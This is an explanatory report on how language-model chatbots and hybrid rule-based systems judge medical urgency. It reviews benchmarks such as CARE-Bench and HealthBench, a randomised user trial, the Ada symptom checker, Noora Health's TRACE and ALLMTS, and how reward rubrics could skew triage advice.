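On 20 May 2026, Hua and colleagues typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT-5.5. The chatbot first told the user to sit or lie down, avoid driving and sip water. It then said to call 911 now if the dizziness was "new/severe" or came with any of 12 other signs, from chest pain to a head injury. Next, it repeated many of the same signs, crediting two health organisations, and listed common causes such as dehydration. It ended with four questions.

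Each part of the reply is defensible, but together they leave the user with three possible next steps: rest, call an ambulance or answer the questions. Hua and colleagues consider asking questions the right action, because the user's message contains too little detail to choose a level of care. One-sided weakness would mean an emergency, while a skipped meal followed by a quick recovery might need only self-care. The questions start after about 160 of the reply's 195 words, so an average adult would take roughly 40 seconds to reach them. Someone who is dizzy and frightened may stop at "Call 911 now" or at "Sip water".

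The emergency condition is also hard to apply. Most people who type "I feel dizzy" have only just become dizzy, so a literal reader would call an ambulance every time. Other readers will assume the warning doesn't apply to them and skip it, along with the 12 signs that matter. Hua and colleagues cite a 2003 national survey in which only 12% of US adults had proficient health literacy. They didn't test this reply on readers, though, so the confusion is only a reasonable prediction.

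A shorter reply could put the deciding question first: "Sit down now. Do you have weakness or numbness on one side, slurred speech, chest pain or a severe headache? If so, call 911. If not, tell me when this started and whether you can walk normally." This keeps the emergency warning but bases it on signs the user can check immediately.

Some invented numbers illustrate how useful such a question is. Suppose 1,000 people send the message and 20 of them have an emergency. Sixteen of those 20 have one of the listed signs, and so do 49 of the other 980. As in the first section, a needless emergency visit causes harm H, and a missed emergency causes 100H.

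| Response | Needless visits | Missed emergencies | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone to rest | 0 | 20 | 2,000H |
| Send everyone to the emergency department | 980 | 0 | 980H |
| Ask first, then send people who report a sign | 49 | 4 | 449H |

Asking does best here only if people answer. If those who don't reply stay at home, asking beats sending everyone for care only while fewer than about a third of users drop out. A question about danger signs should therefore come with an instruction for someone who can't answer, such as calling for help if they are alone and getting worse.

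### Cases written and scored by a model

GPT-5.5 drafted the CARE-Bench cases, reviewed and revised them, and later coded the replies. It was also one of the 11 models tested. It ranked eighth when the models were given the instruction, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. A doctoral student in public health screened the cases that GPT-5.5 had flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement.

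The "ask" labels have the weakest clinical basis. The builders gave 285 of the 286 "ask" stages that label because they judged that an important fact was missing, and only one because the original clinician had directly recommended asking. A different doctor might have given advice at some of those stages, so the 33.5% is less certain than the figures for urgent care. The coding is also less certain for asking than for urgent care. Two people checked 120 of GPT-5.5's codes and agreed with 95% and 85% of them, compared with 99% and 95% for whether a reply recommended urgent care.

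Some of the instruction's apparent benefit may come from more replies finishing within the length limit. Without the instruction, 14% of replies were cut off and scored as too cautious about recommending care, when a longer reply might have been right. That share fell to 4% with the instruction.

The patients also provide new facts at each stage regardless of the model's earlier replies, so the model receives information about fainting even if none of its replies included a question about it. Real users may leave out an important fact unless someone asks.

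### Later evidence that doesn't change the answer

Asking helps only if the assistant uses the answers. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models do this in emergency department triage. The test used 475 conversations between a nurse and a patient, 425 simulated from hospital records and 50 written by clinicians. At five points in each conversation, six models rated urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5 based on what had been said so far.

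The team measured agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and large errors lower the score more than small ones. When the models received the complete hospital record, they scored between 0.59 and 0.70. When they received conversations instead, they scored lower at every point in the conversation, and did about as well after the first four turns as at the end. Those four turns contain the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for coming in.

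Removing the complaint changed the scores, while removing later parts of the conversation made almost no difference. When the complaint came at the end, the scores recovered once the models reached it. This suggests that the models depend on the complaint itself rather than just on whatever they read first, although shuffling the turns also affected the results.

The later turns contained useful evidence. Three emergency clinicians read 50 of the simulated conversations and chose when they had heard enough to decide. They tended to wait longer than the models and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. The best model, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma, scored 0.30. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could list danger signs from the later turns, so the models seem able to find the facts but give them too little weight. In the four open models, the average probability of the correct level fell by a factor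 of two to six as the conversation went on.

Results on CARE-Bench are more hopeful. On its public test cases, average accuracy with the instruction was 58% across all stages and 74% at the final stage, when the models had all the information. Part of that gain arises because final stages rarely call for asking a question, the action models handle worst. The cases also tend to put the deciding fact in a short, clear update, whereas in an emergency department conversation the evidence, including vital signs, is spread over about 20 turns.

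A conversation about personal data could resemble either test. Someone might start with a watch screenshot that shows a pulse of 118 and mention a swollen calf six messages later. The assistant could list all the facts again and reassess the urgency before giving its final advice. This precaution is sensible, but none of these studies tested it. Srirag and colleagues tried simpler fixes: extended reasoning, a prompt that made the model plan first, and a vote among five answers. None of them removed the plateau, and four of the six models did worse with every one.

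### What happened when people used the chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process with people. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain (Reuters, 2026). Almost 1,300 people in the UK had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as see a family doctor or go to hospital. The team randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any other method they liked. Most people in the last group used a search engine.

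The team also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. The figures below come from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* and Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 35% | About 44% |
| People using other methods | Over 40% | No worse than chatbot users |

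Accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points for identifying the condition but only about 12 points for choosing the right action, partly because the models weren't very good at choosing the action on their own. They identified the condition in nearly every scenario but chose the wrong level of care in more than four out of ten. With the symptom checkers, too, a correct diagnosis didn't guarantee correct triage advice.

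In the conversations, information was lost in both directions. People tended to give details a few at a time and often didn't know which ones mattered, and the chatbots sometimes fixed on a single term, as Ranji also points out in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis.

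GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to get medical help immediately. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o said it could be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark room. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News that nobody knows exactly why the wording had such an effect.

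The word "suddenly" is a clinical clue, because a headache that peaks within seconds or minutes can mean a bleed. An assistant could have recovered the missing detail by asking how quickly the pain came on. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so the second message warranted emergency advice even without that detail.

The trial has two main limits as a guide to current assistants. It used leading models from late 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. The participants were also healthy people acting out a written case. A real patient can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, but may be too frightened or confused to describe symptoms clearly. The comparison with other methods is still strong evidence, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start.

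### An app that let users book the next step

Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues got more encouraging results with real patients in *From Advice to Action* (2026). They studied Ada, a symptom checker built into the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. Between November 2023 and October 2024, 1,470 adults said what care they planned to seek, answered Ada's questions, read its report and stated their plan again. The app then offered links to suitable services, such as a video consultation. The team used health records and an email survey to find out what people did next.

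A third of users changed their plan straight after reading the Ada app's report, and the share who were unsure fell from 12.6% to 5.0%. Three senior CUF doctors judged what level of care was appropriate without seeing Ada's advice or the patients' plans. Among people who didn't go to the emergency department, 30% had planned appropriate care before using the app, and 64% eventually received appropriate care.

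Most of that improvement came after users had seen the booking links and had up to two weeks for their symptoms to change. Immediately after the report, only 35% had an appropriate plan, although the doctors judged that Ada had recommended the right urgency in 77% of cases. The links may have helped by making the right choice easy, but the team had no record of who clicked on them.

| Care | Planned before the app | Care people used |
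|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 356 | 214 |
| Family doctor or other primary care | 117 | 302 |
| Emergency department | 96 | 152 |
| Home or pharmacist | 55 | 49 |
| Unsure | 93 | 0 |

The largest shift was from specialists to primary care. That probably explains much of the gain in appropriateness, and it has more to do with choosing the right kind of doctor than with judging urgency. The paper's table shows that more people went to the emergency department than had planned to, although its discussion refers to fewer emergency visits. Many of them may have been right to go. Doctors judged 95 of 132 emergency visits appropriate, and 54 of those 95 were by people who hadn't originally planned one.

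Of the 96 people who had planned an emergency visit, 37 chose something else. Doctors could review 29 of these 37 decisions and considered 27 of them right. Of the other two people, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected wrist fracture, and both had ignored Ada's advice to seek emergency care.

Another safety comparison is less convincing. Cotte and colleagues report that 2.4% of people who chose less urgent care than planned later needed the emergency department, compared with 9.8% of people who went there directly and later returned. But most of the first group had never planned an emergency visit, so they were probably less ill from the start. Private hospital admissions also required a large deposit, and the records didn't include patients who went to public hospitals instead.

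Germany's research ministry funded the study with European Union money. Six of the 11 authors work for Ada and four for CUF, though CUF's statisticians checked the analysis independently of Ada. About 4% of the 33,746 people CUF invited enrolled, and the researchers learned the next steps of only half of the participants. They also told users not to use Ada in an emergency.

The study's main limitation was that it had no control group. People change their plans as symptoms improve or worsen, and some would have gone to primary care without the app. In a British pilot, *Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, 86% of 494 respondents in a family doctor's waiting room said Ada hadn't changed what they would do next. But they were already at the surgery, so they had less left to decide.

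A controlled experiment by Kopka and colleagues gives better evidence that a structured checker can help. The checker raised correct decisions from 53% to 65%, and Cotte and colleagues report that recognition of self-care cases rose from 13% to 37%. Recognition of emergencies also improved, and under-triage didn't increase. Checkers may have helped when a general language model did not because they ask fixed questions and recommend a single level of care, but neither trial tested those features separately.

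### What single cases can show

The Winters lawsuit, described in the first section, is the most detailed public claim that a chatbot delayed emergency care. According to Quartz (2026), the complaint alleges that Winters consulted ChatGPT for months and that it told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that in October the family of a Seattle woman also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice. She had died from epilepsy after tapering off her medication. No court has yet tested these allegations.

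A Reddit post in September described a case in the other direction. A man kept dropping his chopsticks at dinner, his right hand was numb, his mouth looked uneven and his speech sounded strange. He then seemed to improve, and his family thought he could sleep it off. TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke* reports that ChatGPT told them it sounded like a stroke or something related and urged them to get emergency help even though the symptoms were fading. This was the right advice because stroke symptoms that disappear can still be an emergency. The post is anonymous, so it is weaker evidence than a medical record.

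If the messages are genuine, such cases show that a chatbot can make a particular mistake or catch a particular emergency, and they can also show how it happened. For example, the advice Winters says he received set a condition he could meet only by having more episodes.

Single cases can't show how often either outcome occurs. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. If it gave dangerous advice to one in a million of them, about 300 people a week would receive it, enough for many lawsuits. A much worse assistant could produce just as many grateful posts. People also have little reason to publicise a needless hospital visit, so both kinds of story probably leave out over-triage. It is also unclear what would have happened without the chatbot, since the stroke patient's family might have called for help anyway.

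### How to word urgent advice

These studies suggest that a clear urgency message needs one main action, a time limit, a short reason and the signs that would change the advice. Suppose the person with a pulse of 118 now reports shortness of breath and a swollen calf. The assistant could reply: "Go to the emergency department now. Don't wait until morning, and don't drive yourself. These symptoms together can mean a blood clot in the lungs. Call an ambulance if you faint, get chest pain or find it harder to breathe."

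None of the studies compared two wordings of the same advice on real readers, so the support for each part is limited.

| Part of the message | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| One action, placed first | Partly tested. The CARE-Bench instruction raised 10 of 11 models' scores, but five missed more urgent stages, and no patients read the replies. |
| A time limit | Not tested separately. Ada used limits such as "same day" and "2–3 days", along with questions, explanations and links. |
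| A short reason | Not tested separately. Cotte and colleagues cite interview research in which people followed advice that felt clear, reassuring and feasible. |
| Signs that would change the advice | Not tested on readers. |
| A link or number for the next step | Tested only as part of Ada's app, without a control group. |

The time limit an assistant gives for seeking care should fit the hour and the services available. Late at night, "call the out-of-hours line now" is more useful than "see a doctor today". A precise limit also prevents the confusion in the ChatGPT Health replication, where judges had to fit same-day advice into a category that allowed a wait of up to 48 hours.

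The list of signs should be short and limited to those the user can check at home. A sign that nearly everyone already has, such as "new" dizziness, makes the condition useless. If there is a quick home test, such as a finger-prick test for a low overnight glucose reading, the advice should use it.

Longer explanations are useful when there is no hurry. Naheed Ali, a physician quoted by Tanatarova, suggests asking a chatbot for several possible causes, the warning signs and its sources, then taking the notes to a doctor. This is good preparation for an appointment, but in an emergency the same request could produce another reply like the one about dizziness. The assistant can first tell the user what to do, then offer the causes.

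A fairly simple trial could test the wording. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either the 195-word dizziness reply or a short one, then ask them after 30 seconds what they would do. Half the scenarios should need no emergency care. Otherwise, a reply could look better just because it sends more people to hospital, whether or not they need to go.

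## Language models combined with fixed triage rules

A language model can recognise the danger signs in a message and still recommend the wrong level of care. Some developers therefore use the model to work out what the person is describing and fixed rules to determine how urgent it is. Noora Health, a non-profit, uses one such system, TRACE, to help its nurses find emergencies among messages from families in India.

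### Why Noora Health replaced its first system

Noora Health supports a programme that teaches families in Indian district hospitals to care for mothers and newborns, and its staff answer the families' questions over WhatsApp after they go home. Its nurses receive more than 50,000 medical questions a month and have to identify which patients need immediate in-person care. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the software that helps the nurses do this. Nine of the paper's ten authors work for Noora Health.

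In the first version, a language model read each message alongside a list of danger signs, decided whether the message described an emergency and wrote out its reasoning. Nurses could correct the decision. The team tuned the system to catch as many emergencies as possible, because a missed one does more harm than a false alarm. The system caught real emergencies faster, but the number of messages made false alarms a burden. If 10% of 50,000 messages a month were false alarms, nurses would have about 165 to clear every day.

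Such alarms can arise from the prompt itself. A similar study, *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), tested models on WhatsApp messages to an unnamed maternal health organisation in India. Its prompt instructs the model to label any headache, back pain, leg pain, bleeding or dizziness as an emergency, although back pain is common in pregnancy. Even so, four leading models correctly labelled only 65% to 68% of the true emergencies, so a cautious prompt doesn't guarantee few missed emergencies.

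Noora Health's first system was also hard to correct. To find out why it made a mistake, staff had to read the model's reasoning one message at a time. Any change to the prompt could affect other answers, so the team repeated the full evaluation each time. The list of danger signs also left out the decision tree that clinicians follow, in which the same symptom can be urgent for one patient and minor for another.

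### How TRACE reaches a decision

TRACE handles a message in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, translates the message into English. Families write in seven languages, usually in Roman script.
2. The model extracts symptoms from a fixed vocabulary that clinicians wrote. The vocabulary links 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms, so "jhatkay" and "fits" both become "seizure". The model also extracts context, such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age.
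3. A rule engine combines these facts with the patient's profile and care programme, then decides whether the message is an emergency. Of the 231 rules the clinicians prepared, 141 need only a symptom, and 90 also need a second symptom or some context.
4. A nurse sees the decision and can overrule it.

The combination rules come closest to how a clinician thinks.

| Patient | Symptom | When it counts as an emergency |
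|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | Burning when passing urine | She also has a fever |
| Pregnant | Leg pain | The leg is also swollen and red |
| Pregnant | Baby moving less | She is in the second or third trimester |
| Recently gave birth | Leg swelling | She also has chest pain or trouble breathing |

How urgent a fever is depends on the child's age. Suppose a mother writes that her child has a temperature of 38.3°C. The model extracts "fever", and the engine works out the child's age from the delivery date on file. If the baby is ten days old, a newborn fever rule classifies the message as an emergency. If the child is three years old, fever alone triggers no rule, so the message is an emergency only if it includes something else, such as difficulty breathing.

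The medical reason, according to *Conundrums in the Management of Febrile Infants under Three Months of Age*, is that young infants have immature immune systems, haven't finished their first vaccinations and may show few early signs of severe infection. About 1% to 3% of those with a fever have an invasive bacterial infection such as meningitis, so fever alone can be enough to meet the 1% threshold from the first section. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, puts children under three months with a temperature of 38°C or more in its high-risk group. For children over six months, it advises against using temperature alone to identify serious illness.

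The exact age limit is a judgement. Umana and Waterfield (2025) explain in *Prevalence of Invasive Bacterial Infection Among Febrile Infants* that UK and European guidelines recommend blood and urine tests for feverish infants up to 90 days old, while US guidance treats those over 60 days as lower risk. A rule engine has to use one limit, but a clinician can see which one and change it.

### What changed in the test

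Jagga and colleagues compared four designs on 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Design | Emergencies found (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version: model with a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 | 75% |
| Model with the clinicians' rules in its prompt | 123 | 87 | 74% |
| TRACE without context from the message | 119 | 71 | 77% |
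| TRACE | 119 | 73 | 76% |

In this test, TRACE found 36 more emergencies than the first version but also raised 29 more false alarms. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the redesign is still an improvement if a missed emergency is much worse than a false alarm.

Most of the gain came from writing the rules into the model's prompt, which caught 40 more emergencies than using the list of danger signs. When a rule engine made the decision instead, the system missed four more emergencies and raised 14 fewer false alarms, but both differences could be due to chance. Extracting context from the message made no measurable difference either, perhaps because the patient's profile already supplied most of it.

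Two of Noora Health's clinicians provided the reference labels by labelling every message in the full dataset. They agreed on 83% of the messages, and the senior clinician's label was used when they disagreed. Part of TRACE's 24% error rate may therefore reflect cases on which clinicians disagree.

### What the deployment figures measure

Noora Health began using TRACE in June 2026. By the time of the paper, the system had triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses marked about 5,080 of the flagged messages (17.8%) as over-escalations. This is the false share of alarms, not the share of minor cases that TRACE over-triaged, and it implies a positive predictive value of about 82%, compared with 62% in the test.

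The two settings differ. TRACE wrongly flagged 26% of the non-emergencies in the test. If it had done the same in deployment, it would have flagged more than 18.7% of messages even if none were emergencies. Everyday messages probably include many routine questions that are easy to dismiss. Jagga and colleagues also acknowledge that nurses label messages under time pressure and can make mistakes. Nurses may therefore leave some false alarms unmarked, so the true share of false alarms could be higher than 17.8%.

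The evidence on missed emergencies is weaker. Nurses can mark an unflagged message as an emergency, and they did not report more misses than before, but the paper gives no count. In the test, the previous system missed 64 of 147 emergencies and TRACE missed 28. If that improvement carried over to deployment, misses should have fallen by more than half, but the reported lack of an increase does not show whether they fell at all.

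TRACE left 123,886 messages unflagged. Nurses handle those too, but a nurse who trusts the software may read an unflagged message less carefully. If TRACE and the nurse both miss an emergency, nobody records it. The family may go to hospital without writing again, or the patient may recover at home.

Clinicians could estimate the number of missed emergencies by rereading a random sample of unflagged messages without seeing TRACE's decision. If they read 1,000 and found no emergencies, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%. That could still mean about 370 missed emergencies among all unflagged messages. Noora Health plans a randomised trial of the whole chatbot service, which would measure patient outcomes.

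### Following the guidelines that telephone nurses use

TRACE makes a yes-or-no decision in one area of medicine. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar design to 314 guidelines for adults who phone a nurse. Each guideline lists questions from the most urgent level of care to the least. One question is whether vomit contains red blood or black material, other than a few red streaks that appeared only once.

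GPT-5.2 picks the guideline that fits the patient's main complaint, then answers each of its yes-or-no questions. The program recommends the level of care attached to the most urgent "yes". Some answers lead to a more suitable guideline, where the process restarts.

The team tested ALLMTS on 566 invented intake notes with 14 possible dispositions.

| Method | Right | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
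|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 with the text of the chosen guideline | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |

On a subset of 50 notes, ALLMTS under-triaged one and made no other errors. The unaided and web-search versions over-triaged up to 50% of the same notes, depending on the urgency scale. Five expert nurses chose the right disposition 94.4% of the time.

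The comparison gives ALLMTS an advantage because LaGrange Medical Software, which owns the guidelines, also wrote the notes and built each one to test a particular question in a guideline. GPT-5.2 on its own had to match LaGrange's standard without seeing it. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 67% when it only had to choose among five broad levels of urgency. All the authors work for Vstorm, which developed ALLMTS as LaGrange's partner, and they acknowledge that the evaluation is circular.

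ALLMTS did much worse on other cases. It was right on 58% of 37 adult cases from the 2015 symptom checker audit, about the same as the 57% the checkers scored on all 45 cases at the time. On 43 cases from another study it scored 41%, and in more than half of its errors there it reached no answer. Clinical experts thought the cases in both sets often lacked a detail the guidelines require.

That problem would be worse with ordinary users. ALLMTS treats any symptom the note leaves out as absent. This is reasonable when a nurse has already interviewed the caller and recorded which important symptoms they don't have, but someone who types "I feel dizzy" hasn't ruled out a weak arm. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version with an "unknown" answer that leads to a follow-up question or a referral to a nurse.

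### When a separate rule engine improves accuracy

The written policy produced most of the improvement in ALLMTS, as it did in TRACE. Giving GPT-5.2 the right guideline raised accuracy by 43 points, and making it answer each question separately added another five.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, found a larger benefit from having a rule program make the decision instead of the model. They gave small language models and the program the same structured facts about patients with lung cancer, and had each choose the treatment guideline that applied. The program agreed with clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases. The best result for a model with the rules in its prompt was 59.5%, and step-by-step reasoning or worked examples didn't improve it. Larger models probably follow written rules more reliably, so the gap may be smaller for the leading chatbots.

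The split also needs good rules. When Srirag and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to list red flags in simulated triage conversations, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 per conversation in the most urgent cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. A rule that sent everyone with a red flag to hospital would therefore over-triage many minor cases, even if the models extracted every fact correctly. Rules based on combinations of symptoms and context can better separate the most urgent cases from the least urgent.

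### An audit trail for each decision

A rule engine makes errors much easier to trace, even where it adds little accuracy. TRACE records the translation, the extracted symptoms, the context and the rule that fired. Jagga and colleagues used these records to trace four mistakes.

| Message | Error | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pregnant woman has a blood pressure of 167 | Missed emergency | The rule covered only women in the high-risk programme | Clinicians widen the rule |
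| Nine months have passed, and so has the operation date | Missed emergency | The vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy | Clinicians add a symptom and a rule |
| What should be done about swelling on an unborn baby's lungs? | False alarm | The model extracted "breathing difficulty", as if the mother had it | Engineers correct the extraction |
| Bleeding continues a month after a caesarean | False alarm | The rule covered any prolonged bleeding | Clinicians narrow the rule |

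With a rule engine, the recorded rule is the actual cause of the decision. A model's written explanation is a weaker record, because the model may have reached its answer in some other way. In the ECG tests, models sometimes gave a correct diagnosis but cited features that weren't on the trace. A model still uses judgement to extract the rule engine's inputs from the user's message, but a reviewer can check them against the original.

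ALLMTS keeps a similar record, including the answer to every question and any switch between guidelines. A nurse who disagrees with the advice can find the answer that produced it. After a death, a hospital could use such a record to determine whether the model misread the note or the guideline was wrong.

Clinicians have added 48 rules to TRACE since June. Jagga and colleagues argue that clinicians can do this without a costly new evaluation, because new rules don't affect the extraction. A new rule can still cause false alarms, as the bleeding rule did. As a simple safeguard, the team could run each new rule on the symptoms already extracted from past messages and see which decisions change. The team chose not to fine-tune a model on its labelled messages, since that would put the policy into model weights that clinicians can't read or edit. Clinicians would have the same difficulty with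 thresholds that a model learns in training.

### Extending the design to sensor data

The same division of work could suit a glucose sensor or a watch. Validated software would compute the measurement and check its quality, a rule would set the alarm limit, and the language model would explain the result and ask for missing information. Researchers have built versions of these parts, mostly for purposes other than triage.

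*AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a system in which tested code does the calculations. A language model turns the user's question into a query but isn't given the stored record. Across nine models and 100 questions about simulated people, accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than when the models were given the raw data. Excluding answers that hit the length limit and a question whose reference answer matched the system's own rule reduced the gain to about 7 points. On a separate benchmark, the original system refused more of the questions it couldn't answer (84% against 48%) but was less accurate on the rest (50% against 56%).

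The code also guards against some of the faults described in earlier sections. AskWearables compares a reading with the person's own recent values from the same device, and starts a new baseline when the device changes. That would avoid mistaking a difference between two watches for a rise in resting heart rate. Cui and colleagues' glucose system flags a result if the person wore the sensor for less than 70% of the period.

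A rule can also set a limit that the model can't cross. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), a language model proposes insulin doses, but a fixed safety layer cancels any dose beyond the background supply when glucose is fairly low and falling fast. An equivalent triage rule would set a minimum level of urgency, so the model could recommend faster care than the rule requires but not slower care.

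Some dangers need a rule that combines several pieces of information. For the person with type 1 diabetes who is vomiting with a glucose of 160 mg/dL, the rule could require emergency care if the ketone level is 3 mmol/L or more, or if the vomiting continues and the person can't test for ketones. The sensor supplies the glucose reading, the model identifies the vomiting from the message and asks about ketones, and the rule determines whether emergency care is required.

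Simple threshold rules can cause too many alarms. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) report in *From Days to Minutes* that such rules flag about half of the readings from home monitoring devices as urgent. In their alternative, Sentinel, Claude Opus 4.6 can look up a patient's history and medication before it judges a reading of blood pressure, oxygen or weight. Compared with the majority vote of clinicians, Sentinel caught 23 of 24 emergencies, over-triaged 22.5% of readings and under-triaged 8.1%.

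The authors work for AnsibleHealth, which developed Sentinel, and they tested Sentinel on past readings. The comparison with threshold rules is good evidence that context matters, but it doesn't show that a model beats rules that include context, such as TRACE's. Sentinel also gave the same answer in all five runs for only 83 of 100 readings, whereas fixed rules always give the same answer for the same data.

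### Missing rules, wrong facts and unusual illnesses

A rule engine can't catch an emergency that its rules don't cover. In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much a second check can add. MATRI, a maternal health chatbot in India, screens each message with rules and a search for similar symptom descriptions. If the message passes, a language model drafts a reply, which another check can replace with advice to seek care.

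In a test of 450 messages, MATRI caught 88.5% of the 270 that needed care the same day or sooner and raised false alarms on 13.3% of the other 180. The first screen made 103 of the 263 escalations, so alone it would have caught at most 38% of the 270. But a second check can also add mostly false alarms, as the urgency judge did in Zhu and colleagues' heart monitoring test, so developers need to count both missed cases and false alarms for each layer.

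Rules can also be badly calibrated, even when experts write them. Red Whale's *Feverish illness in children under 5* summarises a 2022 study of NICE's traffic-light system for children with a fever. The system rated 94% of the children amber or red, and had a sensitivity of 58.8% and a specificity of 68.5%. The sensitivity and specificity presumably count only some of those ratings as positive, since specificity would otherwise be far lower. A rule engine using such a system would consistently reproduce its errors.

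Fixed rules can also fail because they receive wrong facts. When Lu and colleagues replaced structured facts with a free-text summary and a model's own estimate of the cancer stage, the rule program's agreement with clinicians fell from 67.0% to 24.7%, even though the rules hadn't changed. The language of a message can also affect whether the rules receive correct facts. Khullar and colleagues examined one model's errors on messages in Roman script. The model had understood 73% of the Hindi messages it misclassified, so a rule engine might have corrected many of those errors. It had understood only 26% of the Telugu messages it misclassified, so rules would mostly have received the wrong facts.

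An assistant can reduce these errors by confirming the key facts with the user before it applies a rule: "Your baby is ten days old and has a temperature of 38.3°C. Is that right?" If the age is missing, it should ask for it. TRACE can't yet ask such questions, so Noora Health trains its nurses to ask them.

Illnesses with unusual symptoms are the hardest for fixed rules to cover. *CPGPrompt* (2026), which has a language model work through guidelines as decision trees, had consistent difficulty with cases that required clinical judgement or depended on subtle cues. For example, a heart attack can occur without chest pain and cause nausea and exhaustion, each of which is usually harmless. Adding a rule for every such combination would bring back the false alarms.

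Noora Health leaves the final decision to nurses and doctors, who can act on a worrying message that matches no rule. A consumer assistant has no nurse to do this, so it shouldn't assume a person is safe just because no rule matches. ALLMTS gave no recommendation for 9 of its 566 notes, which is better than defaulting to home care. In the same situation, a consumer assistant could ask another question or give the user the number of a nurse helpline.

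## Training and tuning models to judge urgency

Noora Health keeps its triage rules outside the language model so that clinicians can read and edit them. Other developers try to make the model itself better at judging urgency by changing its training, its prompt or the form of its answers. This differs from teaching a model to read data, as LuminaECG's makers did with ECG traces, because a model can read a result correctly and still choose the wrong level of care. All these methods need a score to optimize, and how that score weighs missed emergencies against false alarms affects the advice the model gives.

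### Physician rubrics as a training signal

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own scoring criteria written by physicians. A criterion adds points for something a good reply should contain or subtracts points for something harmful. A language model decides which criteria a reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

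HealthBench is a test, but a developer can use the same kind of score as a reward in training:

1. The model writes several replies to the same message.
2. The grader scores each reply against the rubric.
3. Training makes the replies that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.
4. The process repeats over thousands of conversations.

Omissions in a rubric affect what the model learns. Suppose a parent writes that their two-year-old has a runny nose and a temperature of 38°C but is playing and drinking normally. The table shows two invented rubrics for this message.

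| Criterion | One-sided rubric | Balanced rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how to care for the child at home | +5 | +5 |
| Lists signs that would need urgent care | +5 | +5 |
| Tells the parent to go to the emergency department now | +5 | −8 |
| Score of a calm reply (meets the first two) | 67% | 100% |
| Score of an alarming reply (meets all three) | 100% | 20% |

If six of eight replies are calm and two are alarming, the average score under the one-sided rubric is 75%. Training would then make alarming replies more common, even though the child needs only home care.

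HealthBench's emergency-referral theme includes non-emergencies to guard against this. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 453 of the theme's conversations, each of which most of the physicians had put in the same category. Of these, 139 were emergencies, 134 were non-emergencies and 180 were conditional cases, in which the right advice depends on missing facts. In September 2026 the team asked five models to choose the category, with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. The team also gave them 135 decision points from CARE-Bench, 37 of which called for asking a question. One of the models, Jev, picks from fixed options instead of writing text.

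| Model | HealthBench: conditional cases recognised | HealthBench: non-emergencies labelled as emergencies (of 134) | CARE-Bench: chose to ask when it should (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 86% | 0 | 3 |
| GPT Sol | 76% | 3 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 70% | 0 | 3 |
| GPT Luna | 62% | 6 | 4 |

The models rarely mistook a non-emergency for an emergency. But they only had to choose a category, so a model that did well here could still write an alarming reply.

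The first and last columns differ partly because the benchmarks define a good answer differently. Under HealthBench's definition of a conditional case, a model can either ask about the missing facts or describe the situations that would need emergency care. CARE-Bench accepts only the question. The reply to "I feel dizzy" that listed 12 emergency signs could therefore earn credit under HealthBench's definition and count as a mistake in CARE-Bench. Training a model on one benchmark would encourage a habit that the other penalises.

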